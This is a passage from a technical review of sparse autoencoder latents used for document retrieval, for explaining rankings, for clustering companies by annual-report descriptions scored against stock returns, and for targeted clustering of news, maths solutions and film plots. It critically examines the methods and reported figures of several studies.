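| BERT, without search training | not given | 0.245 |
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

Contriever and Nomic compare one vector per text, and both do at least as well with their latents as with the original vectors. Nomic's gain is too small to mean much, because Clavié and colleagues report BM25 scores with settings tuned to each dataset. GTE-ModernColBERT compares vectors for every token, which leaves less for the latents to recover, and they score nearly five points lower than the original model. BERT's low score shows that the useful structure comes from search training, not the SAE.

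The effect of compression is clearest on LIMIT, a benchmark of deliberately simple queries on which single-vector models do poorly. Contriever finds 2.7% of the relevant documents in its first 20 results, while BM25 over its latents finds 51% and plain BM25 on words finds 95%. Contriever's token vectors evidently contained much of the information that its single vector could not represent.

BM25 suits these latents because their frequencies resemble those of words. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. BM25's IDF weighting depends on that spread between common and rare entries. SPLADE has no very common entries, and BM25 works badly on it.

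Two other 2026 systems also train the model for search. In *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) build a retriever called SPLARE from Llama-3.1-8B and an existing SAE with about 131,000 latents. They apply SPLADE's pooling to the latents, freeze the SAE and fine-tune the language model underneath it. In their tests, SPLARE consistently beats a SPLADE model built on the same Llama when queries are in other languages or from unfamiliar fields. They describe it as the first learned sparse retriever to rival the best dense models on MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark.

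Shrinking the index also hurts SPLARE less than the SPLADE model. Keeping only the 100 strongest entries per document instead of up to 400 lowers SPLARE's score by 2% and the SPLADE model's by more than 6%. With up to 400 entries, searching MS MARCO takes about 5 ms per query, not counting the time Llama needs to encode the query. The SAE works best on a layer about two thirds of the way through the language model. Formal and colleagues argue that freezing the SAE keeps its latents interpretable, but fine-tuning changes its input activations, so labels written before fine-tuning would need rechecking.

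Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026) also fine-tune the SAE's encoder in SAE-SPLADE, which they describe in *From Tokens to Concepts*. They start from DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, use 65,536 latents, and report accuracy comparable to SPLADE's with more efficient search. Training for reconstruction and search at the same time made the results worse. They attribute this to a conflict between the two aims, because reconstruction has to preserve everything in the activations, while search needs only what bears on relevance. Kang, Wang and Xiong had found that adding a search objective to the loss helped, possibly because the BGE embeddings they reconstructed were already built largely for search, whereas DistilBERT's activations serve general language tasks.

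### Training on medical relevance labels

MS MARCO supplied both the training and most of the test data for the SAEs on BGE and SimLM. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on one medical collection and then searched five others. The training collection, CURE, has 244,600 texts from the biomedical literature and 2,000 clinical questions, of which 1,400 served for training and 400 for testing. Their loss joins reconstruction with a matching term known as InfoNCE:

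$$L=L_{rec}+\lambda L_{NCE},\qquad L_{NCE}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}+\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ii}$ is the cosine similarity between the sparse code of query $i$ and that of a relevant passage, and the sum over $j$ runs over passages treated as irrelevant, mostly drawn from other queries. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the term reacts to differences in similarity. If $\tau=0.1$, the relevant passage scores 0.8 and a single irrelevant one scores 0.6, the fraction is 0.88. Training pushes it towards 1 by widening the gap between the two scores. Kang, Wang and Xiong's term preserves the embedding model's existing scores, while InfoNCE can improve on them because it uses human relevance judgements.

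The table gives nDCG@10 in percent for SAEs on BGE (a larger model than the one Kang, Wang and Xiong used) and on Google's Gemini embeddings. "No limit" means the code can have as many active latents as the original embedding has dimensions, so it is no longer sparse.

| Collection | BGE, original | BGE, 256 active | BGE, no limit | Gemini, original | Gemini, 256 active | Gemini, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
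| CURE (training) | 53.1 | 60.5 | 61.9 | 52.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| MIRIAD | 77.2 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 84.4 |
| NFCorpus | 38.2 | 35.6 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| Bioinformatics | 27.0 | 28.1 | 27.2 | 51.4 | 44.8 | 46.5 |
| Biology | 12.7 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 32.9 | 26.4 | 22.7 |
| Medical Sciences | 27.8 | 29.1 | 27.3 | 52.5 | 47.9 | 38.7 |

On new questions about CURE, the sparse codes gain about seven points, mostly from the relevance labels. Bouchacourt and Brison also trained a layer of the same size as the embedding, with no sparsity. The matching term improved that layer too, and without the term it did no better than the original embeddings.

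Outside CURE, the sparse Gemini codes lose between four and seven points on every collection. The BGE codes gain about a point on two collections and lose two to three on the others. Bioinformatics, Biology and Medical Sciences, which pair questions from online forums with web pages and Wikipedia, differ most from CURE's research articles. On Biology and Medical Sciences, the limit on active latents protects against over-fitting, as the Gemini columns show, but the original embeddings still perform better. A hospital that already has a good general embedding model and no labelled questions would lose accuracy by switching to these codes.

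The labels also transferred in part. When a small language model predicted activations from the labels, as in O'Neill and colleagues' test, the correlation was 0.44 on CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the other collections. The averaged answers of five clinicians reached a correlation of 0.81 on 30 of the 60 latents with the best scores. That is a good result for the best labels, but it doesn't show how well people could use a typical one.

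The studies disagree about how wide the dictionary should be. Formal and colleagues found that accuracy rises steadily with width, while Clavié and colleagues saw no meaningful gain beyond 32,768 latents. In the medical study, the smallest dictionary did at least as well as the larger ones when 256 or fewer latents were active. The difference may be partly because SPLARE's language model can adapt to a wide dictionary during fine-tuning, and because the medical SAEs had only 1,400 labelled questions.

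### What the latents explain about a ranking

A dense retriever returns a similarity score that doesn't show why one passage ranked above another. With latents, an analyst can list the ones that a query and a passage share. Park and colleagues do this for the query "which pathogen depends on living cells". The right passage explains that viruses need a living host, but SimLM left it out of the first thousand results and ranked a passage about immune defences near the top. The query and the wrong passage share a latent about the immune system. The right passage activates a latent about viruses needing host cells, but the query does not.

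Bouchacourt and Brison trace a similar mistake. For a query about laboratory monitoring of newborns on oral retinoids, a class of drugs, a passage on acne patients ranks fourth and the passage with the answer ranks 23rd. The acne passage scores higher on the latents for laboratory, retinoids and surveillance because it repeats those words. It scores zero on the latent for infant health, the one condition that should have excluded it. The explanation is incomplete, since these four latents make up 53% of the acne passage's similarity score and 35% of the correct passage's.

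Park and colleagues also tested whether people can follow such explanations. Six graduate students saw the labels and strengths of a passage's latents and used them to pick the passage out of ten candidates with 94% accuracy. The other nine were chosen at random, so a rough idea of the subject was enough. The students also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher, and were right 90% to 94% of the time. They could also read the passages for this task, and no comparison group worked without the labels, so it is unclear how much the labels helped.

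Shared latents do not necessarily cause a score. Kang, Wang and Xiong tried to show that latents control the ranking by amplifying the query's top latent in the relevant documents, which raised MRR to 1.0. But they had used the relevant documents to decide what to amplify and then scored the search by whether it found them. Bouchacourt and Brison call this a closed loop, which shows that relevance can be recovered from the latents but not that anyone could find the right latent in advance. A fairer example from the same work is the query "What is the primary focus of a university education?". Amplifying a latent for jobs and wages raised the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three, and amplifying one for learning raised the number of learning-related passages from three to five.

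Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, test the link to the score more directly. They suspect that some of what makes a document relevant, such as its main message or possible uses, is too faint in the embedding for an SAE to pick out. For each training document, a language model writes a summary, a statement of purpose, and a set of questions and answers. Small networks then learn to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding, so explaining a search requires no text generation. They train one SAE on all these kinds of embedding together. A latent enters the explanation if it fires on the query and on either the document's embedding or one of the three predicted ones.

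For a query about Marx's account of profit and a passage on surplus value, an ordinary SAE finds only two shared latents, one for explanations of economic theory and one for detailed explanations of concepts. Xetrieval finds "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution", which are much more informative. But neither fires on the document's own embedding, so the explanation may reflect what the small networks added rather than what the retriever used.

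Cai and colleagues checked for this by removing the part of the original document embedding that lies along the decoder directions of the chosen latents, then scoring the document again. On seven collections, similarity to the query fell more than with the same number of latents from an ordinary SAE. Keeping only that part of the embedding raised the similarity, again by more than with the ordinary SAE. Latents that fired on the document but not on the query had the opposite effect. The latents Xetrieval lists therefore do lie along directions that affect the score, at least as a group, but the test gives little evidence about any single latent.

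### Relevance here means subject matter

In all these collections, a passage counts as relevant if it answers the question or deals with its subject. The latents also mostly represent subjects. Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort their latents, and more than half stood for broad topics, such as archaeology or software development. A third responded to a particular word in any context, such as "bridge", and a tenth to a narrow meaning, such as buying. Words with several senses still cause problems in the systems that work on whole passages. For example, one of the strongest latents in BGE's code for a text on divorce lawyers' fees has a label that begins with "tennis, courts, wimbledon".

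Shin and Kim report latents in E5 that match syntactic and pragmatic categories as well as semantic ones. But knowing that a text has an apologetic tone or contains step-by-step reasoning rarely helps to find the passage that answers a question, so a matching loss does little to preserve latents for such properties. Ranking texts by properties they show without mentioning would require a different kind of relevance judgement, which none of these benchmarks contains.

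## Grouping companies by their written descriptions

Unlike search benchmarks, document collections that someone wants to cluster rarely come with human judgements to check the results against. In *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2025) used share prices instead. They clustered companies by the descriptions in their annual reports and checked whether the share prices of companies in the same cluster moved together. They used the whole SAE embedding, without first choosing a property to group by, such as the type of customer.

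Investors compare companies to spread risk and to hedge, which means offsetting one holding with an opposite bet on a similar company. They often rely on industry codes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses SIC codes, and many investors use GICS, which has 11 sectors and 163 sub-industries. Each system puts a company in one category even if it runs two different businesses, and someone has to keep the codes up to date. Earlier researchers clustered dense embeddings of company descriptions instead, but an investor can't tell from a dense embedding why two companies are in the same cluster.

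### From an annual report to one vector

Companies listed in the US describe their products, subsidiaries and competitors in a yearly report to the SEC. Molinari and colleagues started with 220,275 of these reports from 1993 to 2020. They dropped companies that had since left the stock market or had less than five years of data, and reports that were too long for the reader model or had missing or very short descriptions. This left 27,888 reports from 1996 to 2020, or about 1,100 a year.

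The reader model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the SAE was a public one from the research group EleutherAI, with 131,072 latents, 128 of them active per token. EleutherAI trained it on activations from the previous version of the model, Llama 3 8B, on general text. If Molinari and colleagues did run the newer version, their activations differed slightly from those the SAE was trained on. They took activations from layer 30, about 90% of the way through the model, because the last layers deal more with predicting the next word.

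To get one vector per company, they summed each latent's activations over all tokens, as Clavié and colleagues did, instead of max-pooling. The sum reflects how much of the text covers a subject, which is a strong clue to the kind of business. A landlord's report may mention tenants hundreds of times, while a software company's may mention them once, in a note about its office lease.

The vectors stay sparse even when summed over thousands of tokens. In an earlier version of the work, Molinari, Tregubiak and colleagues (2024) report that about half of the latents never fire on the descriptions, a quarter fire once and an eighth fire twice. Many latents in a general-purpose dictionary are unrelated to business.

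Molinari and colleagues then shortened the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of latents that vary most between texts. They kept 4,000 combinations, which preserve 90% of the variation. PCA makes the distances faster to compute and reduces the influence of latents that rarely fire. However, each of the 4,000 numbers is a blend of many latents, so the vectors used for clustering are no more readable than a dense embedding.

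### Clusters from a spanning tree

Molinari and colleagues define the distance between two companies as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their PCA vectors. They compute it for every pair of companies in the same year and build a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the companies using the links whose total length is smallest. They then cut every link longer than a threshold $\theta$. Each group of companies that is still connected is a cluster.

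In an invented example, a collection contains an office landlord, a shopping-centre landlord, a hotel owner and a drug maker. The two landlords are 0.05 apart. The hotel owner is 0.2 from the shopping-centre landlord and 0.4 from the office landlord, and the drug maker is at least 0.7 from all three. The tree keeps the links of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.3, the first three companies form a cluster and the drug maker is left alone. The office landlord and the hotel owner share a cluster despite being more than 0.3 apart, because the shopping-centre landlord connects them. In a large collection, such chains can join companies that have little in common.

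The method produces new clusters each year, so nobody has to update a code when a company changes its business. But each company belongs to only one cluster in a given year, so the method represents a company with two businesses no better than an industry code does.

The threshold decides how similar two companies must be. Molinari and colleagues normalised the distances, and their best threshold was −3.13, presumably meaning 3.13 standard deviations below the average distance. If distances followed a normal distribution, about one pair in 1,100 would be that close. They chose the threshold that gave the highest correlation of stock returns within clusters in two parts of the data, one covering 25% and the other 50%. Because the main result also covers those years, they added a stricter version that sets each year's threshold using only the previous five years.

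### Scoring clusters with stock returns

A stock's monthly return is the percentage change in its price over a month, and Molinari and colleagues use its logarithm. For each pair of companies in a cluster, they compute the Pearson correlation of the two companies' returns over the year. If $\bar\rho_i$ is the average correlation in cluster $i$ and there are $K$ clusters, the score for that year is

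$$MC=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bar\rho_i$$

The final score is the average over all years. Putting all companies in one group gives a score of 0.161, which measures how much stocks move together regardless of their business.

They compared the SAE clusters with two sets of industry codes, the detailed SIC codes and 12 broad divisions derived from them. They also compared the clusters with BERT, SBERT (a version of BERT adapted to compare sentences) and Google's PaLM-gecko, three embedding models that had done well in earlier work on company similarity. The Sharpe ratio in the last column measures the profit of a simulated trading strategy relative to its risk.

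| Method | Correlation within clusters | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SAE embedding | 0.359 | 12.18 |
| SAE embedding, threshold from previous five years | 0.385 | 9.69 |
| SIC codes | 0.231 | 9.70 |
| 12 broad divisions | 0.187 | 7.58 |
| PaLM-gecko | 0.219 | 10.57 |
| SBERT | 0.219 | 7.69 |
| BERT | 0.198 | 7.58 |
| All companies together | 0.161 | not given |

The SAE clusters score 0.198 above the figure for all companies together, compared with 0.070 for SIC codes and 0.058 for the best dense embeddings. The stricter version shows that this result does not depend on having seen the test years. Its higher score is less informative because it covers only 2001 to 2020, while the other rows also include the late 1990s. Its correlation peaked in 2020, when the pandemic made the whole market move together.

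### How much of the lead comes from the SAE

The table compares complete pipelines, which differ in more than their vectors. For the dense embeddings, Molinari and colleagues followed the earlier work by compressing each vector to six or seven numbers with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together. They then applied spectral clustering, which divides all the companies into a fixed number of groups. Among the settings searched, those with the highest return correlation had 10 groups for BERT, 27 for PaLM-gecko and 49 for SBERT. With about 1,100 companies a year, 49 groups would average about 22 members each.

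The spanning tree does not have to place every company in a sizeable group. A company without a close neighbour stays alone and presumably drops out of the score, since it has no pairs. Molinari and colleagues found that the score is highest when only very similar companies are linked and falls towards 0.161 as the threshold loosens. A strict threshold can therefore raise the score by leaving out companies that are hard to place. In the earlier version, they acknowledge that the analysis mainly concerns the most similar pairs, which limits the number of clusters.

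Small clusters also have a large effect on the score because every cluster has the same weight. If a cluster of two companies has a correlation of 0.6 and a cluster of fifty has an average correlation of 0.2, the score is 0.4, although 1,225 of the 1,226 pairs are in the large cluster. Molinari and colleagues don't report how many SAE clusters there are or how many companies each contains, so it is hard to know how much of the lead comes from small clusters.

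Clustering the dense embeddings with the same spanning tree would separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the clustering method. Molinari and colleagues suggest the reverse test, applying a common method such as K-means to the SAE embeddings, as future work. Another useful comparison would be Llama's activations without the SAE, since Llama 3.1 8B is much larger and newer than BERT and may represent the descriptions better. Without that comparison, the result supports using a large language model at least as much as it supports using an SAE.

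The results depend heavily on the method. In the earlier version, Molinari and colleagues also summed the latents and reduced them to 4,000 numbers with PCA, but they compared companies by adding up absolute differences instead of using cosine distance, and linked pairs using a distance threshold instead of building a tree. The resulting clusters scored 0.24, compared with 0.23 for SIC codes. They also trained a simple classifier on one year's returns to predict which companies would move together the next year, and clusters based on its predictions scored 0.29. Splitting those clusters by SIC code raised the score to 0.45. The codes may add information that the descriptions lack, but splitting also makes the clusters smaller.

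### The trading test

The Sharpe ratios come from pairs trading, a strategy that bets on two similar stocks returning to their usual price relationship after they drift apart. Within each cluster, Molinari and colleagues looked for pairs whose monthly returns had a correlation above 0.95 between 2002 and 2013. They kept the pairs that passed a test for cointegration, meaning that some weighted difference between the two prices stays around a stable level. They simulated trading these pairs from 2014 to 2020, opening a position when the gap between the prices moved more than one standard deviation from its average and closing it when the gap returned to the average or reached two standard deviations.

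This test is weaker evidence about the clusters than the correlations are, because the filter on past returns mostly determines which pairs are traded and the clusters only supply the candidates. Few pairs of separate companies move that closely together for 12 years, so the results may rest on a small number of them. The test excludes companies that later left the stock market, which removes some of the worst trades, such as a pair in which one company goes bankrupt. The simulation also ignores trading costs. Real strategies rarely keep a Sharpe ratio above 2 or 3 for long, so values near 10 reflect the simulation more than the quality of any grouping. Molinari and colleagues advise caution with these figures. The stricter SAE version has the higher correlation but no advantage over SIC codes in this test.

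### Tracing a cluster back to its latents

Because PCA blends the latents, Molinari and colleagues have to work out afterwards which ones matter to a cluster. They set one latent to zero in every company's vector, apply the PCA again and measure how much the distance between each pair of companies in the cluster changes. The latent's importance is the sum of the absolute changes. They explain the cluster by the smallest set of latents that accounts for at least half of the total importance.

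They do not show any individual cluster with its members, but an appendix to the earlier version describes one latent, number 20155. The words it most promotes in the reader model's output include "tenant", "rents", "space" and "office". The table shows an invented cluster containing only the two landlords from the example above, with a latent of this kind and two others. The table leaves out the PCA for simplicity. The distance between the companies starts at 0.05.

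| Latent | Office landlord | Shopping-centre landlord | Distance without the latent | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants and rented space | 8 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Shops | 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Borrowing | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |

The tenant latent has a larger effect than the other two combined, so it is the explanation. The landlords would be much further apart without it. The shops latent ranks second even though it makes the companies less alike, because the method counts only the size of the change in distance. An analyst reading a longer list would need to know which latents make the companies similar and which describe differences between them.

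PCA causes a further problem because the standard version first subtracts each latent's average over all companies. Suppose a latent for legal boilerplate has the value 10 in every report. Subtracting the average makes it 0 everywhere, so the latent has no effect on the clusters. But if the latent is set to zero beforehand, subtracting the same average makes it −10 everywhere, which gives all companies something in common and changes the distances between them. The method would then wrongly list the latent as important to many clusters.

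The explanations can also be long. In the median cluster, 5% of the latents are important, or 1% with the stricter threshold. If these are shares of the full dictionary, they amount to about 6,600 and 1,300 latents, which is too many to read. If they are shares of the sample of 1,000 latents that Molinari and colleagues examined across 300 clusters, they amount to 50 and 10.

The language model Gemini 2 Flash wrote the labels, then used them to predict where each latent fires. Its predictions were right 62% of the time for the average latent, compared with 51% when it used a random description. For the 1% of latents that are important in the most clusters, they were right 80% of the time. The best labels are therefore useful, but a typical label on company text is only a little better than a guess.

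The explanation is thus partly built into the clustering and partly added afterwards. The latents determine the distances, and their effect can be measured without a language model. A summary written after reading a cluster's members lacks these advantages. But nobody chose the latents as a basis for grouping, and their names depend on a language model's reading of examples. Jiang and colleagues select latents by their labels before clustering, which bases the grouping on the named properties.

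### What returns can judge

Stock returns are a useful check on the clusters because they aren't derived from the text or from any model in the comparison. A language model judging whether the members of a cluster belong together would favour clusters that are easy to describe, and perhaps those built by a similar model. Returns can also be used to test SAE embeddings, dense embeddings and industry codes in the same way, so readable labels give a method no advantage.

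Return correlations are noisy for any one pair of companies, however. A year has only 12 monthly returns, so if the true correlation is 0.2, the measured value would typically be off by about 0.3. Averaging over many pairs reduces this error, but a cluster of two or three companies has few pairs and can score high or low by chance.

Returns also capture only one kind of similarity. Two companies in the same business can have different returns because one wins a lawsuit or takes on heavy debt, and two in different businesses can have similar returns because both depend on the oil price or interest rates. Firms with the same business model in different industries might be the most interesting match for someone studying strategy, yet a test based on returns could count that match as a failure. Molinari and colleagues also set the threshold to maximise return correlation, so someone looking for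 competitors, suppliers or takeover targets would have to reset it using examples of those.

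## Clustering solutions, news and film plots by a chosen property

Molinari and colleagues clustered companies using every latent. Jiang and colleagues instead use targeted clustering, which first keeps only the latents whose labels match a chosen property, such as reasoning style. The method worked well on news paragraphs written for the test and found plausible groups among mathematics solutions. It found weaker groups among film descriptions and failed on tweets.

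### From a request to a set of latents

Llama 3.3 70B is again the reader model, and an average of 121 of its SAE's 65,536 latents are active per token. After the texts are converted to SAE embeddings, clustering them takes six steps.

1. The analyst states the goal in a sentence, for example that she wants to cluster news articles by topic.
2. A language model turns the sentence into key phrases, such as "sports" and "politics".
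3. A dense embedding model compares each phrase with the labels of all latents and keeps the latents with the closest labels. The sets for the different phrases are merged into one.
4. Every non-zero value among the kept latents becomes 1.
5. The program computes the Jaccard similarity of every pair of texts, and spectral clustering divides the texts into groups.
6. A language model names each group from the latents that distinguish it and from its most typical texts.

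The second step is needed because few latents have a label as general as "topic" or "sentiment". Their labels name particular topics and feelings. The prompt therefore specifies two to four phrases when a property has few possible values, and up to ten when it has many. It also specifies opposites, such as "positive" and "negative", and excludes vague words such as "style".

There is no fixed rule for how many latents to keep. Jiang and colleagues kept 100 per phrase for the news paragraphs and 500 for a single phrase in the mathematics test. Keeping too few can miss part of the property, while keeping too many brings back latents for the subject. Repeated labels make the choice harder. An earlier account of the project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, reports 537 latents in this SAE with the same label, "Offensive request from the user". A search for offensive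 language could fill all 100 places with latents that have that label.

The project's software package, *InterpEmbed*, returns the table of texts and latents along with the labels. Its documentation lists directed clustering as a use but shows no function for it, so an analyst has to filter the latents and run the clustering with other tools.

### Spectral clustering

For 1,000 texts, the Jaccard step produces a 1,000 by 1,000 table of similarities. Spectral clustering can work directly from this table, whereas k-means, a common clustering method, needs coordinates that it can average. Spectral clustering treats the texts as points in a network, with each similarity as the strength of a link, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.

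Write $W_{ij}$ for the similarity of texts $i$ and $j$, and $d_i=\sum_j W_{ij}$ for the total strength of text $i$'s links. A standard version of the method looks for a vector $y$, with one number per text, that makes the following sum small:

$$y^{\top}Ly=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\left(\frac{y_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{y_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2,\qquad L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$$

Here $D$ is the matrix with the values $d_i$ on its diagonal, and $y$ has a fixed length so that it can't shrink to zero. Giving strongly linked texts different numbers adds a lot to the sum, so they tend to get similar numbers. The best vectors are the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. To find $K$ clusters, the method uses $K$ of these vectors to give each text $K$ coordinates, then runs K-means on the coordinates.

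Four invented mathematics solutions show how this works.

| Solution | Subject | Way of writing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Money | "First" and "then" |
| 2 | Time | "First" and "then" |
| 3 | Money | Bare calculations |
| 4 | Time | Bare calculations |

Suppose that, on the reasoning latents, solutions 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.6, solutions 3 and 4 also have 0.6, and all other pairs have 0.1. Each solution's similarities to the other three sum to 0.8. The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is 0, and its eigenvector has the same value for all four solutions, so it doesn't separate them. The next eigenvalue is 0.5, with an eigenvector proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1). K-means then puts 1 and 2 in one cluster and 3 and 4 in the other, which groups the solutions by how they are written.

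Unlike the spanning tree that Molinari and colleagues used, spectral clustering assigns every text to a cluster, including texts that resemble nothing else in the collection.

### Naming the clusters and checking the names

To name a cluster, Jiang and colleagues compare how often each latent fires on texts inside and outside it. A latent that fires on 80% of the texts inside and 10% of those outside is a good candidate for the description. They give a language model each cluster's five most distinctive latents and the five texts most similar to the rest of the cluster. The model receives all the clusters at once and must give each a different name or mark it as unclear.

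Real collections usually have no correct grouping to compare with, so Jiang and colleagues use a measure called per-cluster accuracy. A language model reads each text and picks the cluster description that fits it best. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its texts that the model assigns back to it. Jiang and colleagues prefer this to geometric measures such as the silhouette score, which is higher for compact, well-separated clusters, because a compact cluster may still be of little use to someone exploring a collection.

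Guessing gives an accuracy of about one third with three clusters and 2% with fifty. Accuracy on a single cluster can mislead because it doesn't count texts that the model wrongly assigns to that cluster. With three clusters, a model that assigned every text to cluster 1 would have accuracies of 1, 0 and 0. The average over clusters is safer, because any model that ignores the texts scores exactly one third on average.

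A language model both names the clusters and checks the names. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the labelling and judging in the project. If the naming model bases a name on a superficial feature, such as the first word of each text, the judge can use the same feature and the accuracy will be high. High accuracy therefore shows that the texts in a cluster share a recognisable property, but it need not be the one the analyst asked for.

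### Could a dense embedding have found the same cluster?

Jiang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the SAE clusters differ from those a dense embedding would give. They used conductance, which measures how poorly a group is separated from the rest of a network. In its usual form, for a group $S$ with no more than half of the total link strength, it is

$$\phi(S)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S,\;j\notin S}W_{ij}}{\sum_{i\in S}d_i}$$

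This is the share of the group's link strength that leads out of the group. A value near 0 means a well-separated group. The similarities $W_{ij}$ here come from dense embeddings, even when the cluster comes from the SAE embedding. To judge whether a value is low, they compare it with the conductance of random sets of texts of the same size:

$$z=\frac{\phi(S)-\text{mean of random sets}}{\text{standard deviation of random sets}}$$

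Suppose the dense embedding gives two of the four solutions a similarity of 0.6 if they share a subject and 0.1 otherwise. Random pairs then have an average conductance of 0.667, with a standard deviation of 0.295.

| Pair | What the two share | Conductance | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Subject | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| 1 and 2 | Way of writing | 0.875 | +0.7 |
| 1 and 4 | Neither | 0.875 | +0.7 |

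The pair with the same writing style gets the same score as the pair with nothing in common. A z-score near zero is therefore equally consistent with a real group that the dense embedding misses and with a meaningless one. Only the judge's accuracy can distinguish the two, since a judge could not reliably recover a meaningless group from its description.

Strongly negative z-scores for dense clusters are also unsurprising, because spectral clustering on dense similarities is designed to find groups with low conductance. The size of the score depends on the number of texts as well. Random sets of several hundred texts all have nearly the same conductance, so even a moderate difference can be dozens of standard deviations.

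### News paragraphs with known answers

For a test with correct answers, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write 960 news paragraphs that vary in four independent ways:

- topic: health, technology, sports or politics
- sentiment: positive or negative
- time: a focus on the past, the present or the future
- writing style: factual or narrative

These make 48 combinations, with 20 paragraphs each if the paragraphs are evenly divided. They clustered the paragraphs once for each property, changing only the key phrases. Since a clustering program numbers its clusters arbitrarily, they matched clusters to labels with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing that puts the most texts in the cluster paired with their label.

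The SAE embedding separated the paragraphs well along each of the four properties. The two baselines, a dense embedding and Instructor-Large (an embedding model that takes a written instruction along with each text), mostly grouped the paragraphs by topic, whichever property was the target. Clustering by topic doesn't separate paragraphs by sentiment here, because the two are independent. If one cluster held health and technology and the other held sports and politics, each would be half positive and half negative, and the best pairing of clusters with sentiments would be right for only 50% of the paragraphs.

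An analyst can also combine two of the four clusterings, for instance to see which topics the narrative paragraphs cover.

The result does not require a large reader model. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters compared with Llama's 70 billion. These SAEs also separated the paragraphs along different properties, though the quality varied by property.

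Synthetic paragraphs are an easy case. A model asked to write a negative article will probably make it plainly negative, while real reporting often mixes good and bad news. Topic and tone are correlated in real news, so a cluster of negative articles might contain mostly crime and disasters. The analyst in this test also knew that each property existed and how many values it had, and the number of values presumably set the number of clusters. The test shows that filtering works when the texts express a property clearly and the dictionary has latents for it.

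### Mathematics solutions by reasoning style

The 1,000 mathematics solutions that the dense embedding grouped by subject come from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Jiang and colleagues also clustered them into three groups using the 500 latents whose labels are closest to "step by step reasoning". They gave Instructor a matching instruction to represent the text for clustering by reasoning style.

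| Embedding | Cluster | Accuracy | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Time, distance and speed | 0.417 | −16.0 |
| Dense | Costs, purchases and change | 0.938 | −45.9 |
| Dense | Counting objects | 0.981 | −22.4 |
| Instructor | Time and duration | 0.515 | −15.0 |
| Instructor | Money | 0.978 | −40.1 |
| Instructor | Counting physical objects | 0.879 | −21.6 |
| SAE, 500 latents | Procedures with "First" and "Then" | 0.753 | −2.36 |
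| SAE, 500 latents | Reasoning joined by "so" and "since" | 0.548 | −4.22 |
| SAE, 500 latents | Direct calculations in sequence | 0.731 | −4.26 |

Despite its instruction, Instructor grouped the solutions into nearly the same three subjects as the ordinary dense embedding. The SAE clusters group solutions by how they are written. A typical solution in the first cluster gives instructions to find the number of pills, then find the number of days, and then multiply. A typical solution in the second works out Mark's age from his year of birth and introduces the result with "so". Solutions in the third go from one calculation to the next with little explanation.

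The SAE clusters have an average accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.78 for the dense embedding and 0.79 for Instructor. All three are far above the one third expected from guessing. If the clusters each contain about 333 solutions, guessing would almost never reach 0.40, so the SAE clusters are not random groups. The second cluster is the weakest, as the judge assigned 45% of its solutions to other clusters. This may be partly because the styles overlap. A solution can begin with "First" and also use "so" in every line, but the judge has to choose one description.

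The z-scores confirm that the dense embedding would not have produced these groups, but they are still between −4 and −2. The style clusters are therefore partly related to subject, or to something else the dense embedding captures. For example, a problem about several days in a row suits a solution that uses "first" and "then".

Filtering contributed less here than the table might suggest. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports that the SAE embedding groups these solutions by how they are written even when it uses all latents, and that keeping only the reasoning latents improves the result. That differs from the three messages in the first section, where using all latents grouped the two cooks together. When every text is a short mathematics solution, many of the latents that vary may concern wording and layout, and binarising gives each of them as much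 weight as a latent for money.

Simpler methods might do as well on this collection. Counting the words "first", "then", "so" and "since" could recover much of the grouping, and a language model could sort 1,000 short solutions by style at little cost. Jiang and colleagues compared their clusters only with dense and instruction-tuned embeddings. Clustering on 500 randomly chosen latents would be another useful control, to show how much the labels contribute.

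### Film plots and a table with repeated figures

Jiang and colleagues also clustered short film descriptions from IMDb into five groups. The dense embedding grouped them roughly by genre, such as war, crime, and science fiction and fantasy. The SAE embedding with all latents grouped them by how the description begins. Its five clusters were descriptions that start with "A" or "An", those that name the main character first, those that open with a place or period, those that introduce a pair or small group of characters, and those that begin with "The story of".

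The figures for these SAE clusters are unusable. The preprint's appendix prints the same five accuracies (0.196 to 0.873) and the same five z-scores (−16.8 to −32.6), in the same order, for both the dense clusters and the SAE clusters. Two such different groupings would not agree on all ten values, so this is apparently a copying error. The values probably belong to the dense clusters, because groups based on opening words should not be so compact in the dense embedding. The printed figures therefore don't support the caption's statement that the SAE clusters generally have good accuracy.

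In a separate comparison, the goal was to group texts by how their characters are described. With five clusters, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.2.

| Embedding | Cluster | Accuracy | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
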